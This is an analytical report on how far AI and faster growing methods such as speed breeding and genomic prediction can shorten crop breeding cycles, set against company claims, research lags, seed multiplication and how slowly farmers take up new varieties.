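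Breeders have also tried rapid recrossing on living plants. *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* describes one such attempt with traditional farmers' varieties. Researchers trained a prediction model on 419 lines, used it to choose and recross parents for two consecutive cycles, and then tested lines from every cycle in the field. Because the trials came after the crossing, they did not delay it, but they could still show whether each cycle had brought real improvement.

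Breeders can use a prediction model to recross parents before trial results arrive, but how well this works over many cycles depends on what they learn from the trials. If they use the final trials only to choose which finished line to sell, they lose little by not waiting. But trial results are also used to correct the model, so a team that recrosses parents every year may repeat the same mistake several times before harvest data reveal it. The delay then slows genetic gain as well as the release of new varieties.

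Running many breeding programmes at once helps mainly by improving more crops. Extra teams working on the same wheat would soon add little, because the gains from testing more candidates shrink quickly, but many other crops have few breeders. In AgFunderNews' *Digital twins*, Brad Zamft, head of the US start-up Heritable Agriculture, complains that billions of dollars of research go into a single trait, yield, in just maize and soybeans. If AI made breeding expertise cheap, dozens of neglected crops could improve at the same time, even if each still took years.

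A high rate of gain is less useful in an emergency. When a new strain of rust appears, farmers need a resistant variety soon, and a faster rise in average yields doesn't shorten the wait for one. Amodei points out that medicines with large effects need less testing, and the same might be true of a gene for strong resistance.

### What companies say they have achieved

Several companies say that AI is shortening their timelines or soon will. Most of their figures come from interviews, talks and marketing, without data that would let outsiders check them. World Agri-Tech's *From hype to physical intelligence* (2026), which a conference organiser published before its event, quotes Zamft and managers at Google and Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company. Zamft gave different figures in his slides for a February talk, *AI-driven innovation for crop adaptation* (2026), and in an interview, AgTechNavigator's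 *‘Unicorn ambition, global impact’* (2026). Fruit Today's *Genome editing is a real opportunity to unlock innovation in Europe* reports remarks by Syngenta's chief executive at a seed congress. The other two sources in the table are Bayer's handout *Corn Designed for Today’s Farm Realities* and Morrison's article *Climate stress is forcing agribusinesses and start-ups to collaborate* (2026), about a partnership between the start-up Rainbow Crops and the seed company Vylor.

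| Speaker | What changes | Figure | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Zamft, Heritable | Length of field trials | Up to 50% less | Present result | World Agri-Tech |
| Brad Zamft, Heritable | Number of field trials | 50% fewer | Product description | Zamft |
| Brad Zamft, Heritable | Field trials, in "both cost and time" | 80–90% less | Present ability | AgTechNavigator |
| Brian Crook, Google Cloud | Research and development in crop biotechnology | From 15 years to under 10 | Present trend | World Agri-Tech |
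| Feroz Sheikh, Syngenta | Research time or cost | Even 10% less would be very valuable | Remark, no forecast | World Agri-Tech |
| Jeff Rowe, Syngenta | Research time and cost | About 30% less | Expectation | Fruit Today |
| Bayer | Maize breeding cycle | From 5 years to 4 months | Present result | Bayer |
| Rainbow Crops and Vylor | Breeding timelines | Up to 50% less | Aim | Morrison |

Zamft's three figures, which date from January to April 2026, do not all measure the same thing. Halving the number of trials halves the time only if breeders drop whole seasons. A breeder who tests at four sites instead of eight saves money but still waits for the harvest. In the January article, Zamft credits part of the saving to "product placement", which means working out where existing varieties will grow well. Syngenta uses a model called Pyrgos for the same purpose, according to Syngenta's *How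 AI is helping predict hybrid corn performance before planting*. Such simulated trials can help a farmer find a suitable variety sooner, but they do not create new varieties.

When AgFunderNews asked how Heritable had checked its model, Zamft said it had accurately simulated partners' varieties in places the partners had not told the company about, but he gave no accuracy figure. He made one prediction that outsiders will be able to check, which is that a new strawberry will be on supermarket shelves within four years of the project's start, at a cost of a few million dollars. He called this a "bold, ambitious claim". His slides put the usual time to bring a new product to market at ten years.

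Crook's figure probably doesn't describe ordinary varieties. He says the shorter development time doubles the period in which a company can sell a product under patent. Patents usually last 20 years from filing. If a company files at the start, 15 years of development leave five years of protected sales, and ten years leave ten. This fits a patented trait or another biotechnology product better than a new wheat from a public programme. Google also sells the computing and AI that such work requires. Its estimate isn't fully independent of Heritable's, because Heritable began inside X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects (Zamft, 2025, *Introducing Heritable Agriculture*).

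Syngenta's managers are more cautious. Sheikh, who runs the company's information technology, says that much current use of AI in farming is incremental and warns of investment driven by hype. Rowe's 30% covers research across the whole company, which develops pesticides as well as seeds. In AgNavigator's *How Syngenta is using AI to reinvent agricultural innovation* (2026), another Syngenta manager says that products that now take 10 to 15 years could reach the market "substantially sooner", but he is talking about pesticides. Chemists can design and compare molecules on a computer before they make any, so saving time on pesticides is weak evidence that AI can speed up plant breeding.

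The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), a public research centre, has spent five years testing half of its new African maize lines in the field and predicting how the rest would perform. This cut operating costs by 32% compared with selecting lines on field results alone. A published study of this work went further and used past data to predict the performance of untested lines, which would then go straight to the second stage of trials. CIMMYT's maize coordinator for Africa says this could take a year off the breeding cycle. That would be a useful saving, but far less than the start-ups promise.

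Bayer's claim comes closest to the argument that progress can be fast despite a long wait, because it concerns the breeding cycle rather than the time to release. Four months is about one generation of maize. On its website, in *From Data to Discovery*, Bayer says more cautiously that the saving applies "in selected applications". Testing still takes a long time. Seed World's *The Race to Accelerate Plant Breeding Innovation* quotes Julia Honold, Bayer's North American breeding lead, calling testing in many environments "the most expensive thing we do". The reporter wrote the article after Bayer invited them to a company meeting.

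By the breeder's equation, a cycle 15 times shorter would bring 15 times the yearly gain if accuracy, intensity and genetic spread stayed the same. Honold expects the rate of gain to keep rising and compares the coming change to the jump that followed the first use of hybrids, but she gives no figure. Bayer could measure the real effect by growing hybrids from before and after the change side by side in the same fields. A clear answer might take several years, since hybrids from the faster cycles must pass through the same slow trials before farmers can buy them.

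## The case that institutions and farmers set the pace

Farmers gain nothing from a better variety until they sow it, and many keep sowing old ones for decades. Some researchers therefore expect organisations and habits to slow AI's effects more than technical limits do. If they are right about crops, many farmers would still be growing an old wheat ten years after AI bred a better one, however quickly AI bred it.

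Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They criticise heads of AI companies who predict a century of progress within a few years, citing Amodei's essay as an example. They say such forecasts often ignore organisations, regulation and society. That is only partly fair to Amodei, who counts laws and habits among his five limits but expects AI to help people get around them.

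Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. Their example is the reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They accept the point but ask whether trials could become faster, for instance through computer simulation or different rules. They do not discuss farming, where economists have spent decades measuring how long research takes to produce economic benefits.

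### From research spending to farm productivity

In the United States, public spending on farm research has its greatest effect on productivity about 20 years later. Productivity here means how much farms produce from all their inputs together, including land, labour, machinery and fertiliser. Clancy's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* takes the 20-year figure from *R&D Spending, Knowledge Capital, and Agricultural Productivity Growth* (Baldos, Viens and colleagues, 2019).

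Nobody can follow each dollar from the laboratory to the field, so economists estimate the lag from long records of spending and productivity. Baldos (2023), in *Impacts of US Public R&D Investments on Agricultural Productivity and GHG Emissions*, explains the method. Economists assume that research spending adds to a stock of useful knowledge. It adds little at first, more as farmers take up the results, and less again as newer technology replaces them. They give the spending of i years ago a weight in proportion to:

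(i + 1)^(δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × λ^i

The power of (i + 1) grows with time, while λ^i shrinks because λ is less than 1, so the weight rises to a peak and then falls. The economists scale the weights to add up to 1 over 50 years and look for the δ and λ that best explain how productivity changed. Baldos and colleagues estimated δ at about 0.74 and λ at about 0.86, which puts the peak about 18 years after the spending. By year 20, about 45% of the money has turned into useful knowledge.

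These estimates are uncertain because several curves fit the records almost equally well. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) describes a study of 48 states in which the effect of research on productivity peaked after 24 years. Relating productivity to knowledge linearly rather than logarithmically moved the peak to year 13 but fitted the data less well. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) compared the main models again in *R&D lags in economic models* and preferred one that spreads the effects of research over 50 years.

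Field trials account for only part of the lag, partly because public money also pays for basic science and for research on livestock and machinery. Clancy adds that farms often have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of a new technology. If it works best on large farms, for example, much of the gain comes only after small farms have merged. Economists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that the effect of private research spending peaks after 5 to 10 years and that of public spending after 15 to 25, probably because companies work on products closer to sale.

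For American wheat, Alston and colleagues allow 5 to 10 years for breeding a variety and note that the average variety in the field is about 10 years old. They estimate the total lag at 15 to 25 years. Instant breeding would therefore usually remove less than half of that lag, unless farmers also switched varieties sooner.

### Getting seed to farmers

Once breeders have chosen a wheat variety, seed growers must turn a few sacks of seed into thousands of tonnes. They multiply the breeders' pure stock, called breeder seed, one harvest at a time through the foundation, registered and certified stages. Inspectors check the fields for stray plants, and a limit on the number of generations keeps impurities from building up. Merchants then clean and bag the seed and deliver it to dealers before sowing time.

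Suppose growers sow 100 kilograms of wheat per hectare and harvest four tonnes, 40 times the seed they sowed. Half a tonne of breeder seed becomes 20 tonnes after one harvest, 800 tonnes after two and 32,000 tonnes after three, enough to sow 320,000 hectares. AI cannot speed up those harvests, but it takes only a few to produce seed for a very large area. Growers can also cover more land with scarce seed by sowing it thinly, as they did in the Kansas field.

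Hybrid maize takes more work, because a company must multiply both parent lines before it can cross them. Atlin and colleagues say that seed companies have much to learn each time they bring a new hybrid into production. The companies must also advertise it to farmers and convince millers that it will suit them. A company with few competitors may decide that the expense isn't worthwhile and keep selling the old hybrid.

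Multiplying seed thus explains a delay of several years, but not several decades. Spielman and Smale (2017) write in *Policy Options to Accelerate Variety Change among Smallholder Farmers* that advanced seed markets have hardly any gap between a variety's release and its first use on farms. Elsewhere the gap can be long, and once farmers adopt a variety, they may keep it for many years.

### How old the varieties in the fields are

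Economists use the average age of the varieties farmers grow to measure how quickly farmers change varieties. They multiply each variety's share of the crop's area by the number of years since its release, and add up the results. If farmers sow 70% of their wheat land with a 20-year-old variety and 30% with a 5-year-old one, the average age is 15.5 years.

| Crop and country | Average age in years | Date of estimate | Source |
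|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, Pakistan | 2 | 2011–12 | Spielman and Smale |
| Hybrid maize, United States | 3 | 2016 | Atlin and colleagues |
| Hybrid maize, Ghana | 6 | 2013–14 | Spielman and Smale |
| Rice, Pakistan | 6 | 2011–12 | Spielman and Smale |
| Wheat, Pakistan | 7 | 2011–12 | Spielman and Smale |
| Wheat, United States | 12 | 2003 | Alston and colleagues |
| Wheat, India | 13 | 2007–08 | Atlin and colleagues |
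| Hybrid maize, Kenya | 14 | 2013–14 | Spielman and Smale |
| Teff (a small grain), Ethiopia | 16 | 2010–11 | Spielman and Smale |
| Rice, Bangladesh (five main varieties) | 20 | 2011–12 | Spielman and Smale |
| Rice without irrigation, India | 28 | 2014 | Atlin and colleagues |

The figures are rough. Farmers may misremember variety names, and the Indian wheat and Ethiopian teff estimates rely on how much seed of each variety growers produced. That method misses seed that farmers save from their own harvest, so it probably underestimates the age of the varieties they grow.

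American wheat varieties were about as old as Indian ones, so poverty alone doesn't explain the differences. Wheat and rice farmers can save seed, which gives companies less reason to breed and promote new varieties. Yet Pakistan's wheat and rice farmers switch varieties fairly quickly, and Kenya's maize varieties are old even though hybrid growers need fresh seed each season. Atlin and colleagues blame weak competition between seed companies for slow change where most farmers already buy seed.

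When the average age of the varieties farmers grow stays constant, it delays farmers' gains without slowing them, as a long breeding pipeline does, but farmers fall further behind if that age rises. In India, the average age of wheat varieties rose from 9 to 13 years between 1997–98 and 2007–08. The average release date of the wheat in the fields moved forward by only six years over that decade, so farmers fell about four years further behind breeders.

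Releasing more varieties may not help much. Alston and colleagues count an average of 4.4 new commercial wheat varieties a year in the United States from 1920 to 1959, and 19.4 a year from 1960 to 2003. The average age of the varieties in the fields had already dropped from 33 years in the 1920s to 13 in the 1960s. It hardly changed over the next four decades, despite the higher rate of releases. A breeding programme that used AI only to produce more varieties might have just as little effect on what farmers sow.

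### Why farmers keep an old variety

About 35 years after its release, the Indian rice variety Swarna still covered more than a quarter of South Asia's wet-season rice land, according to Atlin and colleagues.

Several things may explain why farmers keep growing old varieties. The first modern varieties yielded so much more than traditional ones that farmers could see the difference. A later replacement may yield only 5–6% more, about what three or four years of very effective breeding can achieve. A farmer comparing two fields cannot see a gain that small, though trials at many sites can detect it. A new variety may also yield more but fall short in some quality that buyers or the farmer's family care about.

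Seed producers often say that they sell old varieties because farmers ask for them. Atlin and colleagues reply that farmers ask for old varieties because nobody has told them about better ones. Government seed companies have little reason to change this, because it is cheaper to keep producing a popular variety than to introduce a new one.

Trying a new variety is also a bigger risk for a poor family. Spielman and Smale point out that farmers without credit may save old seed instead of buying new, and that cautious farmers want more evidence before they switch. In the Indian state of Haryana, wheat varieties averaged about 7 years old on the largest farms and 10 on the smallest.

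Farmers may not adopt a new variety even if it carries a powerful gene. Breeders added Sub1, a gene that helps rice survive under water, to existing varieties. Atlin and colleagues report that few farmers adopted the improved versions except where flash floods were frequent and severe.

### When new varieties spread quickly

American maize growers are the best counterexample to the claim that farmers will always be slow to adopt new varieties. A new hybrid takes about six years to develop and bring to market, and farmers replace it after three or four. They trust the trial data from companies and public advisers, and will switch for a very small increase in yield. Because companies compete hard for these customers, they have a strong reason to breed better hybrids and sell them promptly.

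Iowa farmers adopted hybrid maize quickly when it was new, planting it on 10% of their maize land in 1936 and 90% four years later, Alston and colleagues report. The country as a whole took 19 years to reach 80%, partly because hybrids bred for Iowa did not suit states such as Alabama, where farmers had to wait for breeders to develop local ones. Some of the apparent delay in adoption was therefore breeding time, which AI might shorten. Transgenic maize later reached 80% in 13 years, with farmers in all the main maize states starting at about the same time.

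Farmers also switch quickly when an old variety fails. Spielman and Smale describe how rust overcame Seher-06, the most popular wheat among farmers surveyed in Pakistan's Punjab province, and other varieties soon replaced it.

Faster breeding could therefore speed up uptake somewhat. If AI doubled yearly genetic gain, a variety that would have yielded 5–6% more than the one it replaced might yield 10–12% more, and farmers would be more likely to notice. They would also lose more each year by keeping an old variety. But a larger gain does not help farmers who cannot buy the seed or don't know it exists.

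How much instant breeding would help depends on the seed market. American farmers grow maize hybrids whose development began, on average, nine years earlier, and instant breeding would remove about six of those years. For Indian wheat, where breeding takes 10 to 15 years and the average variety farmers grow is 13 years old, it would remove about half the delay. In sub-Saharan Africa, developing and delivering a maize variety takes around 30 years, according to research that Atlin and colleagues cite. Maize doesn't take that much longer to grow there than in the United States, so most of the difference must come from how people organise breeding, approval and seed supply.

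The American record also shows that people can shorten these delays without AI. Atlin and colleagues want governments to stop certifying and subsidising seed of outdated varieties, demonstrate new ones to farmers, and set targets for the average age of the varieties being grown, which they suggest keeping below ten years. Rice farmers in eastern India or Bangladesh could then gain more from varieties already released than from several years of faster breeding.

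AI may help breeders find out what farmers want before they choose a variety. The Alliance of Bioversity and CIAT's *How inclusive design is shifting power to farmers* describes a project in Tanzania and Colombia that measures plants with phone cameras and has collected data from 480 farm sites. The camera measurements correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 with reference data. In Tanzania, the researchers also used AI to transcribe farmers' spoken comments in Swahili and sort them by trait, such as yield or cooking time. Breeders must still use these comments to choose lines, and seed growers must multiply those lines, before anyone can tell whether farmers adopt the resulting varieties sooner.

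## How short a plant generation and a breeding cycle can become

Breeders cannot cross a plant until it flowers or sow its offspring until the seed can germinate. They began shortening this wait decades before they had AI, though people who expect slow experiments to limit AI often assume it can't be shortened. Wheat produces one generation a year in the field and up to six under lamps. With faster generations, breeders can fix a line sooner and release it earlier. They can also shorten the breeding cycle if they can tell early enough which plants would make good parents.

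### A second harvest each year

The oldest way to fit more generations into a year is to keep growing plants through the winter. *Speed breeding* (Blinkov, Kroupin and colleagues, 2025), a review of about thirty crops, reports that a greenhouse adds one or two generations each autumn and winter. Breeders can also use outdoor winter nurseries. Maize breeders in the northern United States, for example, can send their autumn harvest to Chile, where it is spring, and have the next generation back in time to sow at home. They pay for land and staff in two countries and for freight between them, and a late harvest or a customs delay can make them miss a season.

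From the 1940s, the American breeder Norman Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year in Mexico, which halved the time needed to fix a line. He grew one in the irrigated north-west over the winter and the other in the cool highlands near Mexico City in summer, taking seed from each harvest to the other site. This method became known as "shuttle breeding". The sites differed in day length, temperature and disease, and Borlaug discarded plants that did badly at either. The wheats he kept could therefore grow in many parts of the world.

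Shuttle breeding usually gives two generations a year, but some breeders have achieved more by combining methods. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* (Habib, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese breeders got five generations of an early-maturing soybean in a year. They grew the plants in summer nurseries and a winter glasshouse, and sowed the seed fresh instead of storing it.

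### Fully inbred plants in one step

Breeders can also skip most of the generations needed to produce a line that breeds true. Pollen and egg cells contain one copy of each chromosome, while the rest of the plant has two. Technicians can grow a pollen or egg cell into a "haploid" plant, which has only one copy, then use a chemical to double its chromosomes. The resulting plant, a doubled haploid, breeds true at once because its two copies are identical.

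Blinkov and colleagues estimate that breeders can get seed from doubled haploids in 1 to 1.5 years. Maize breeders use the method routinely, but it works poorly in several other crops, including soybean. Many of the young plants fail to develop or root, or are albino and cannot photosynthesize, and the chemicals used to double the chromosomes can be toxic. Breeders also need a laboratory and skilled staff.

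A cheaper alternative is single-seed descent, in which breeders grow one seed from each plant every generation and don't select until the lines are fixed. Cobb and colleagues report that this cost the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) $0.74 per line in a greenhouse and $0.29 in a crowded field nursery. The older method of inspecting and selecting plants in every generation had cost hundreds of dollars per line.

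### Long days and unripe seed

Speed breeding shortens each plant generation. Researchers at the University of Queensland developed it from NASA-funded work on growing plants in closed chambers. In 2018, they and their colleagues reported that it could produce six generations a year of spring wheat, barley, chickpea and pea.

Wheat flowers sooner when days are long, so breeders light the plants for about 22 hours a day and keep them at 22–25°C. They harvest the unripe seed 10 to 20 days after flowering and dry it in an oven for up to a week. If the seed is dormant, they break the dormancy with cold or a plant hormone before sowing it. Plants grown this way produce little seed, but single-seed descent needs only one seed from each plant.

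Long days have the opposite effect on soybean and rice, which flower when days are short. Habib and colleagues describe an experiment in which soybeans under constant 22-hour days flowered but never filled their pods. Giving soybeans 12-hour days until they flowered and 22-hour days afterwards worked better.

The table shows the numbers of generations per year that Habib and colleagues compiled. "Calculated" means researchers timed one generation and worked out how many would fit into a year. "Achieved" means they grew the generations one after another.

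| Crop | Usual generations per year | With faster methods | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring wheat, barley, chickpea, pea | 2–3 in a glasshouse | Up to 6 | Calculated |
| Rice | 1–2 in the field | 5.1–6.3 | Calculated |
| Soybean, under lamps | 1–2 | Up to 6 | Calculated |
| Soybean, in nurseries and a glasshouse | 1 in the field | 5 | Achieved |
| Finger millet | 1–2 in the field | 4–5 | Calculated |
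| Winter wheat | 1 in the field | 4 | Achieved |
| Canola | 2–3 in a glasshouse | 4 | Calculated |
| Pigeonpea | 1 | 2–4 | Calculated |

Kabade, Singh and colleagues at IRRI say that their latest method, Speed Breeding 3.0, allows up to six generations a year in wheat, rice and barley. For rice, this is realistic only for the quickest varieties, because each generation can take only about 61 days. *Genomic Selection Integrated with High-Throughput Phenotyping and Speed Breeding* reports that an earlier rice protocol, SpeedFlower, took 58 to 71 days per generation across 198 varieties and other seed samples.

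Several crops cannot reach six generations a year. Winter wheat flowers only after a cold period, which can last up to 70 days. Researchers have cut this to 28 days, but 6 of the 51 wheats tested with the shorter treatment still hadn't flowered 150 days after sowing. Onions need about 12 weeks of cold. Sugar beet normally flowers in its second year, and even plants with a gene for early flowering take four months per generation under constant light. Apple trees take much longer.

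In Nebraska, four generations a year would compress the first four years of the winter wheat timetable into one. Breeders would still need a field season to grow rows and collect enough seed for yield plots. They could then release a variety in year 9 instead of year 12, and the breeding cycle could fall from about seven years to four. However, they now use two of those first four years to expose young plants to hard winters and stem rust, and plants grown indoors would miss that test. *Faster, Smarter, Precise* (Mladenov, Šućur and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger saving, from twelve years to seven, for wheat breeding that combines speed breeding with genomic selection, but describes such figures as best cases.

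Growth chambers cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, and lighting and temperature control account for over half of speed breeding's running costs. Many public programmes in poorer countries lack the money or a reliable electricity supply. Mladenov and colleagues mention a proposal to fit old shipping containers with solar-powered lights and temperature control.

Breeders also can't judge yield in a crowded tray, where roots have little room and plants face neither drought nor a normal season. For some simpler traits, such as wheat height and leaf rust resistance, tray results match field results fairly well.

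Fast methods can also select plants by accident. Soybean lines differ in how well their unripe seed germinates, so harvesting every plant on the same early date favours some lines. In chickpea, one late-maturing type could not get past three fast generations. Habib and colleagues found no study that had checked whether modern indoor methods change the genetic make-up of a soybean population. They recommend reading the plants' DNA before and after using these methods.

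### A robot that pollinates tomatoes

*Engineering Crop Flower Morphology Facilitates Robotization of Cross-Pollination and Speed Breeding* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GEAIR, a system from Chinese researchers that combines speed breeding with gene editing and an AI-controlled robot. In a tomato flower, a tube of pollen-producing anthers hides the stigma, the part that receives pollen. To make a hybrid, workers must remove the anthers by hand and brush pollen from another variety onto the stigma.

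Researchers disabled GLO2, a gene that helps shape the flower. The edited plants produce no usable pollen, so breeders don't have to remove the anthers, and the stigmas stick out where a robot can reach them. The robot moves around the greenhouse, finds the stigmas with cameras and an image-recognition model, and brushes pollen onto them with a mechanical arm.

According to the summary in Gehrke and Puchta's *CRISPR meets AI-based robotics* (2025), the edit alone cut the time people needed to pollinate a flower by more than half in tomato, and similar edits cut it by 76% in soybean. The summary also reports that the robot was about as efficient as people on the edited tomatoes, though somewhat fewer of its pollinations succeeded. The robot's main advantage is that it can work day and night. Hand pollination accounts for more than a quarter of the cost of breeding fresh-market tomatoes in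 China, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Crop Matchmakers* (2025).

Bela reported in *China boosts hybrid crop development speed by 400%* that the system could develop new hybrids in one year instead of five. The one-year figure matches a separate part of the study, in which the researchers edited two genes in a wild tomato to make it compact and able to flower whatever the day length, then crossed it with the GLO2 tomato. Under speed-breeding conditions, they had a stable sixth-generation parent line within a year. It combined disease resistance, tolerance of salty soil and better flavour.

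The robot probably contributed little to that speed. Breeders need cross-pollination to make the first cross and later to produce hybrid seed. In the generations between, they let the plants self-pollinate to fix the line. Most of the saving therefore came from growing generations quickly, which doesn't require a robot. In the University of Queensland's *Co-designing biology and technology unlocks automated plant breeding* (2025), researcher Yasmine Lam likewise credits the study with tackling the manual labour of crossing.

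The claim also leaves out most of what happens after a line is fixed. A seed company would still have to test the hybrids with growers, produce seed in quantity and, in many countries, get approval for gene-edited plants. Gehrke and Puchta call the demonstration "limited in scale". *A robot to pollinate genetically modified tomatoes* (Noisette, 2026), published by a French outlet critical of genetically modified crops, reports that GEAIR was still a research project with no commercial product in April 2026.

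### Crossing young plants chosen by their DNA

Breeders can use a plant as a parent before its line is fixed. Cobb and colleagues say most programmes for self-pollinated crops choose parents only from nearly fixed lines, which lengthens the breeding cycle unnecessarily.

In the 1970s, the oat breeder K. J. Frey and his students developed a faster scheme that still used field trials but completed a cycle in one year. They crossed selected plants, let each offspring self-pollinate, and sowed the resulting seed in small field plots. They then crossed the best families to start the next cycle.

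Cobb and colleagues simulated this approach for rice. The fast programme tested 100 young families a year, whereas the conventional one tested 1,000 lines every four years. Because each young plant provides less seed for plots, the researchers assumed that the fast programme's trials would be less reliable and lowered heritability from 0.3 to 0.2. The fast programme still gained 954 kilograms per hectare in four years, compared with 455 for the conventional one. When they lowered heritability to 0.15, the fast programme gained 686 kilograms. Its yearly gain was thus 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as the conventional programme's, although the researchers assumed that heritability would stay the same through all four cycles.

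Other simulations also favour earlier crossing. The CGIAR Excellence in Breeding Platform's *What is the effect of reducing cycle time?* summarises simulations for several CGIAR programmes. Choosing parents earlier consistently raised the rate of genetic gain for maize in East Africa, as did developing lines sooner for beans in the same region. For sorghum in Sudan, the paper recommends taking parents from both stages of testing, given the accuracy of the trials.

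Estimates of the benefit of speed breeding depend partly on what researchers assume. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* treats speed breeding as 1.6 times faster because it takes five years instead of eight to go from the cross to a selected variety. The researchers adjusted the cycle length after running the simulation, so they assumed that faster growth would change nothing else.

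With genomic selection, breeders can skip the field trial between crosses. They read the DNA of each seedling, or of a chip cut from the seed without damaging the embryo, then discard most and cross the best as soon as they flower. The breeding cycle can then be as short as one plant generation. In 2019, Cobb and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be practical in many crops for some years, because breeders would need very large, expensive training sets.

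### What a shorter cycle costs in accuracy

Suppose a programme starts choosing parents by DNA alone, which cuts its breeding cycle from five years to one but lowers selection accuracy from 0.7 to 0.4. In the breeder's equation, the shorter cycle multiplies yearly gain by 5, and the lower accuracy multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Yearly gain is therefore about 2.9 times as high if selection intensity and genetic spread stay the same. Accuracy would have to fall to 0.14 before yearly gain dropped to its original level.

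The advantage shrinks over repeated cycles unless breeders collect new field data. Most of the DNA markers in a prediction model don't affect yield themselves but lie close to genes that do. Chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation, which separates some markers from those genes. The seedlings also become less closely related to the plants that breeders measured in the field. Selection makes the predictions less accurate too, because once nearly all the plants carry the good versions of the genes whose effects the model estimates well, they differ mainly in genes whose effects it estimates badly.

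Genetic spread also falls, because each cycle uses only a few parents and some gene variants are lost by chance. A population with the equivalent of N equally used parents loses about 1 ÷ (2N) of its genetic variance (the square of genetic spread) per cycle. With 10 parents, the loss is 5% of the variance, or about 2.5% of the spread. A programme that completes five cycles in five years loses variation about five times as fast as one that completes a single cycle in the same period.

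The table shows both effects for the programme with the one-year cycle. It assumes that breeders use 10 parents per cycle and never update the model, and that accuracy falls by a quarter each cycle, a rate chosen only as an example. Gain equals accuracy multiplied by spread, with selection intensity and the starting spread both set to 1. On the same scale, the old programme gains 0.14 a year.

| Year | Selection accuracy | Genetic spread | Gain that year |
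|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Over five years, the fast programme gains 1.18 and the old one 0.70, so the fast programme makes 1.7 times as much progress instead of 2.9 times. By the fifth year, its annual gain is smaller than the old programme's.

Growing plants even faster would not solve this problem. With five generations a year, breeders could make all the gains in the table within one year, but each further cycle would add less. However many cycles they ran, their total gain would never exceed about 1.5, which the old programme would reach in roughly eleven years. To gain more, they would need new field data, which in most crops means waiting for a harvest.

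Breeders can slow both kinds of decline by testing relatives of the newest parents in the field each year and refitting the model, and by limiting how many offspring come from closely related parents. Cobb and colleagues cite research showing that even fairly small breeding populations can keep improving for decades, so falling accuracy is probably the more urgent problem.

### What lamps and AI each contribute

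Breeders have shortened plant generations mainly with lamps, heating, ovens and greenhouses. Kabade and colleagues say a breeding cycle at CGIAR centres usually takes five to six years. They say rapid line fixing reduces this to three or four years, and speed breeding could reduce it to two. AI can help run a speed-breeding facility, for example by measuring plants from photographs, but it doesn't make the plants flower sooner.

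AI can also help breeders choose which plants to cross. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *AI赋能，育种周期开启“4倍速”*, describe a Chinese AI agent whose developers say it cuts the time to breed a mung bean variety from eight years to two. A breeder types in a goal, such as earlier ripening, and the agent recommends parents likely to achieve it with little loss of yield. The agent relies on data that researchers collected from more than 1,500 mung bean samples over six years at five or more trial sites.

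Good recommendations could save years if breeders would otherwise have made several disappointing crosses, but they don't reduce the number of generations needed to fix a line. To fix one in two years, breeders would have to grow about three generations a year. They could do this with a quick crop like mung bean in a warm place or a greenhouse.

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how much AI and faster growing each add to yearly gain. Suppose a programme has a five-year breeding cycle and a selection accuracy of 0.7. By growing a spring cereal under lamps, its breeders could cross plants and fix new lines in about one year, then test them in the field for one season. If accuracy stayed at 0.7, this two-year cycle would raise yearly gain to 2.5 times its original level without genomic prediction. Replacing the field season with genomic predictions would cut the cycle to one year,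 but if accuracy fell to 0.4, yearly gain would rise only a little further, to 2.9 times the original.

Prediction matters more if breeders use it to run several cycles a year, which they couldn't do if they had to wait for a harvest each time. Raising accuracy would also help. With a one-year cycle, an increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise yearly gain from 2.9 to 4.3 times its original level. More sophisticated AI may not be enough to achieve that. In soybean research that Habib and colleagues cite, changing the type of prediction model made little difference to accuracy, while adding more field-tested plants to the training set helped most.

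## Whether prediction can replace field plots

Genomic prediction can save breeders both plots and seasons. Breeders can plant fewer plots if they grow only some lines in a trial and use a model to estimate how the others would have done. To save a season, a model must predict how lines will do in a future year. Models are considerably better at filling gaps in a finished trial than at predicting next year's results, and some of the highest published scores are for filling gaps.

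### From DNA markers to a predicted yield

A prediction model starts from the yields and DNA markers of a training set. A marker is a place where one letter of the DNA differs between lines, and breeders count how many copies of one version each line carries: 0, 1 or 2. The standard model gives every marker a small effect on yield and adds up the effects:

Yield of line i = μ + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₘβₘ + e

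Here μ is the average yield, x is the line's number of copies at each marker minus the average number, β is the effect of one copy, and e is everything the markers don't explain, such as a good patch of soil.

Breeders usually have far more markers than lines, as Belamkar and colleagues did in Nebraska. Countless sets of marker effects would then fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would predict new lines badly. Ridge regression, which breeders call rrBLUP, solves this by choosing the effects that make the following sum as small as possible:

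Σ (measured yield − predicted yield)² + λ × Σ β²

The second term penalises large marker effects, so it shrinks all the estimates towards zero. The penalty λ equals the variance of e divided by the variance of the marker effects, so noisier trials lead to more shrinkage.

Suppose 100 fully inbred lines are split equally between two versions of a marker, and an ordinary regression on that marker alone gives an effect of 50 kilograms per hectare for each copy. Ridge regression multiplies this estimate by 100 ÷ (100 + λ). If λ is 900, the effect shrinks to 5 kilograms. With 2,000 lines and the same λ, the multiplier is 2,000 ÷ 2,900 and the effect shrinks only to 34 kilograms. Testing more lines in the field therefore reduces how much the model shrinks the estimated effects.

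A second form of the model, called GBLUP, works with relatedness instead of marker effects. Osatohanmwen, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *2NPLGBM*, explain that it is equivalent to rrBLUP. It predicts each line from the yields of its relatives, and measures how closely lines i and k are related as:

Relatedness = Σ (xᵢ × xₖ) ÷ Σ 2p(1 − p)

Both sums run over all the markers, and p is the frequency of the counted version of each marker. Breeders can use either form without knowing what any gene does.

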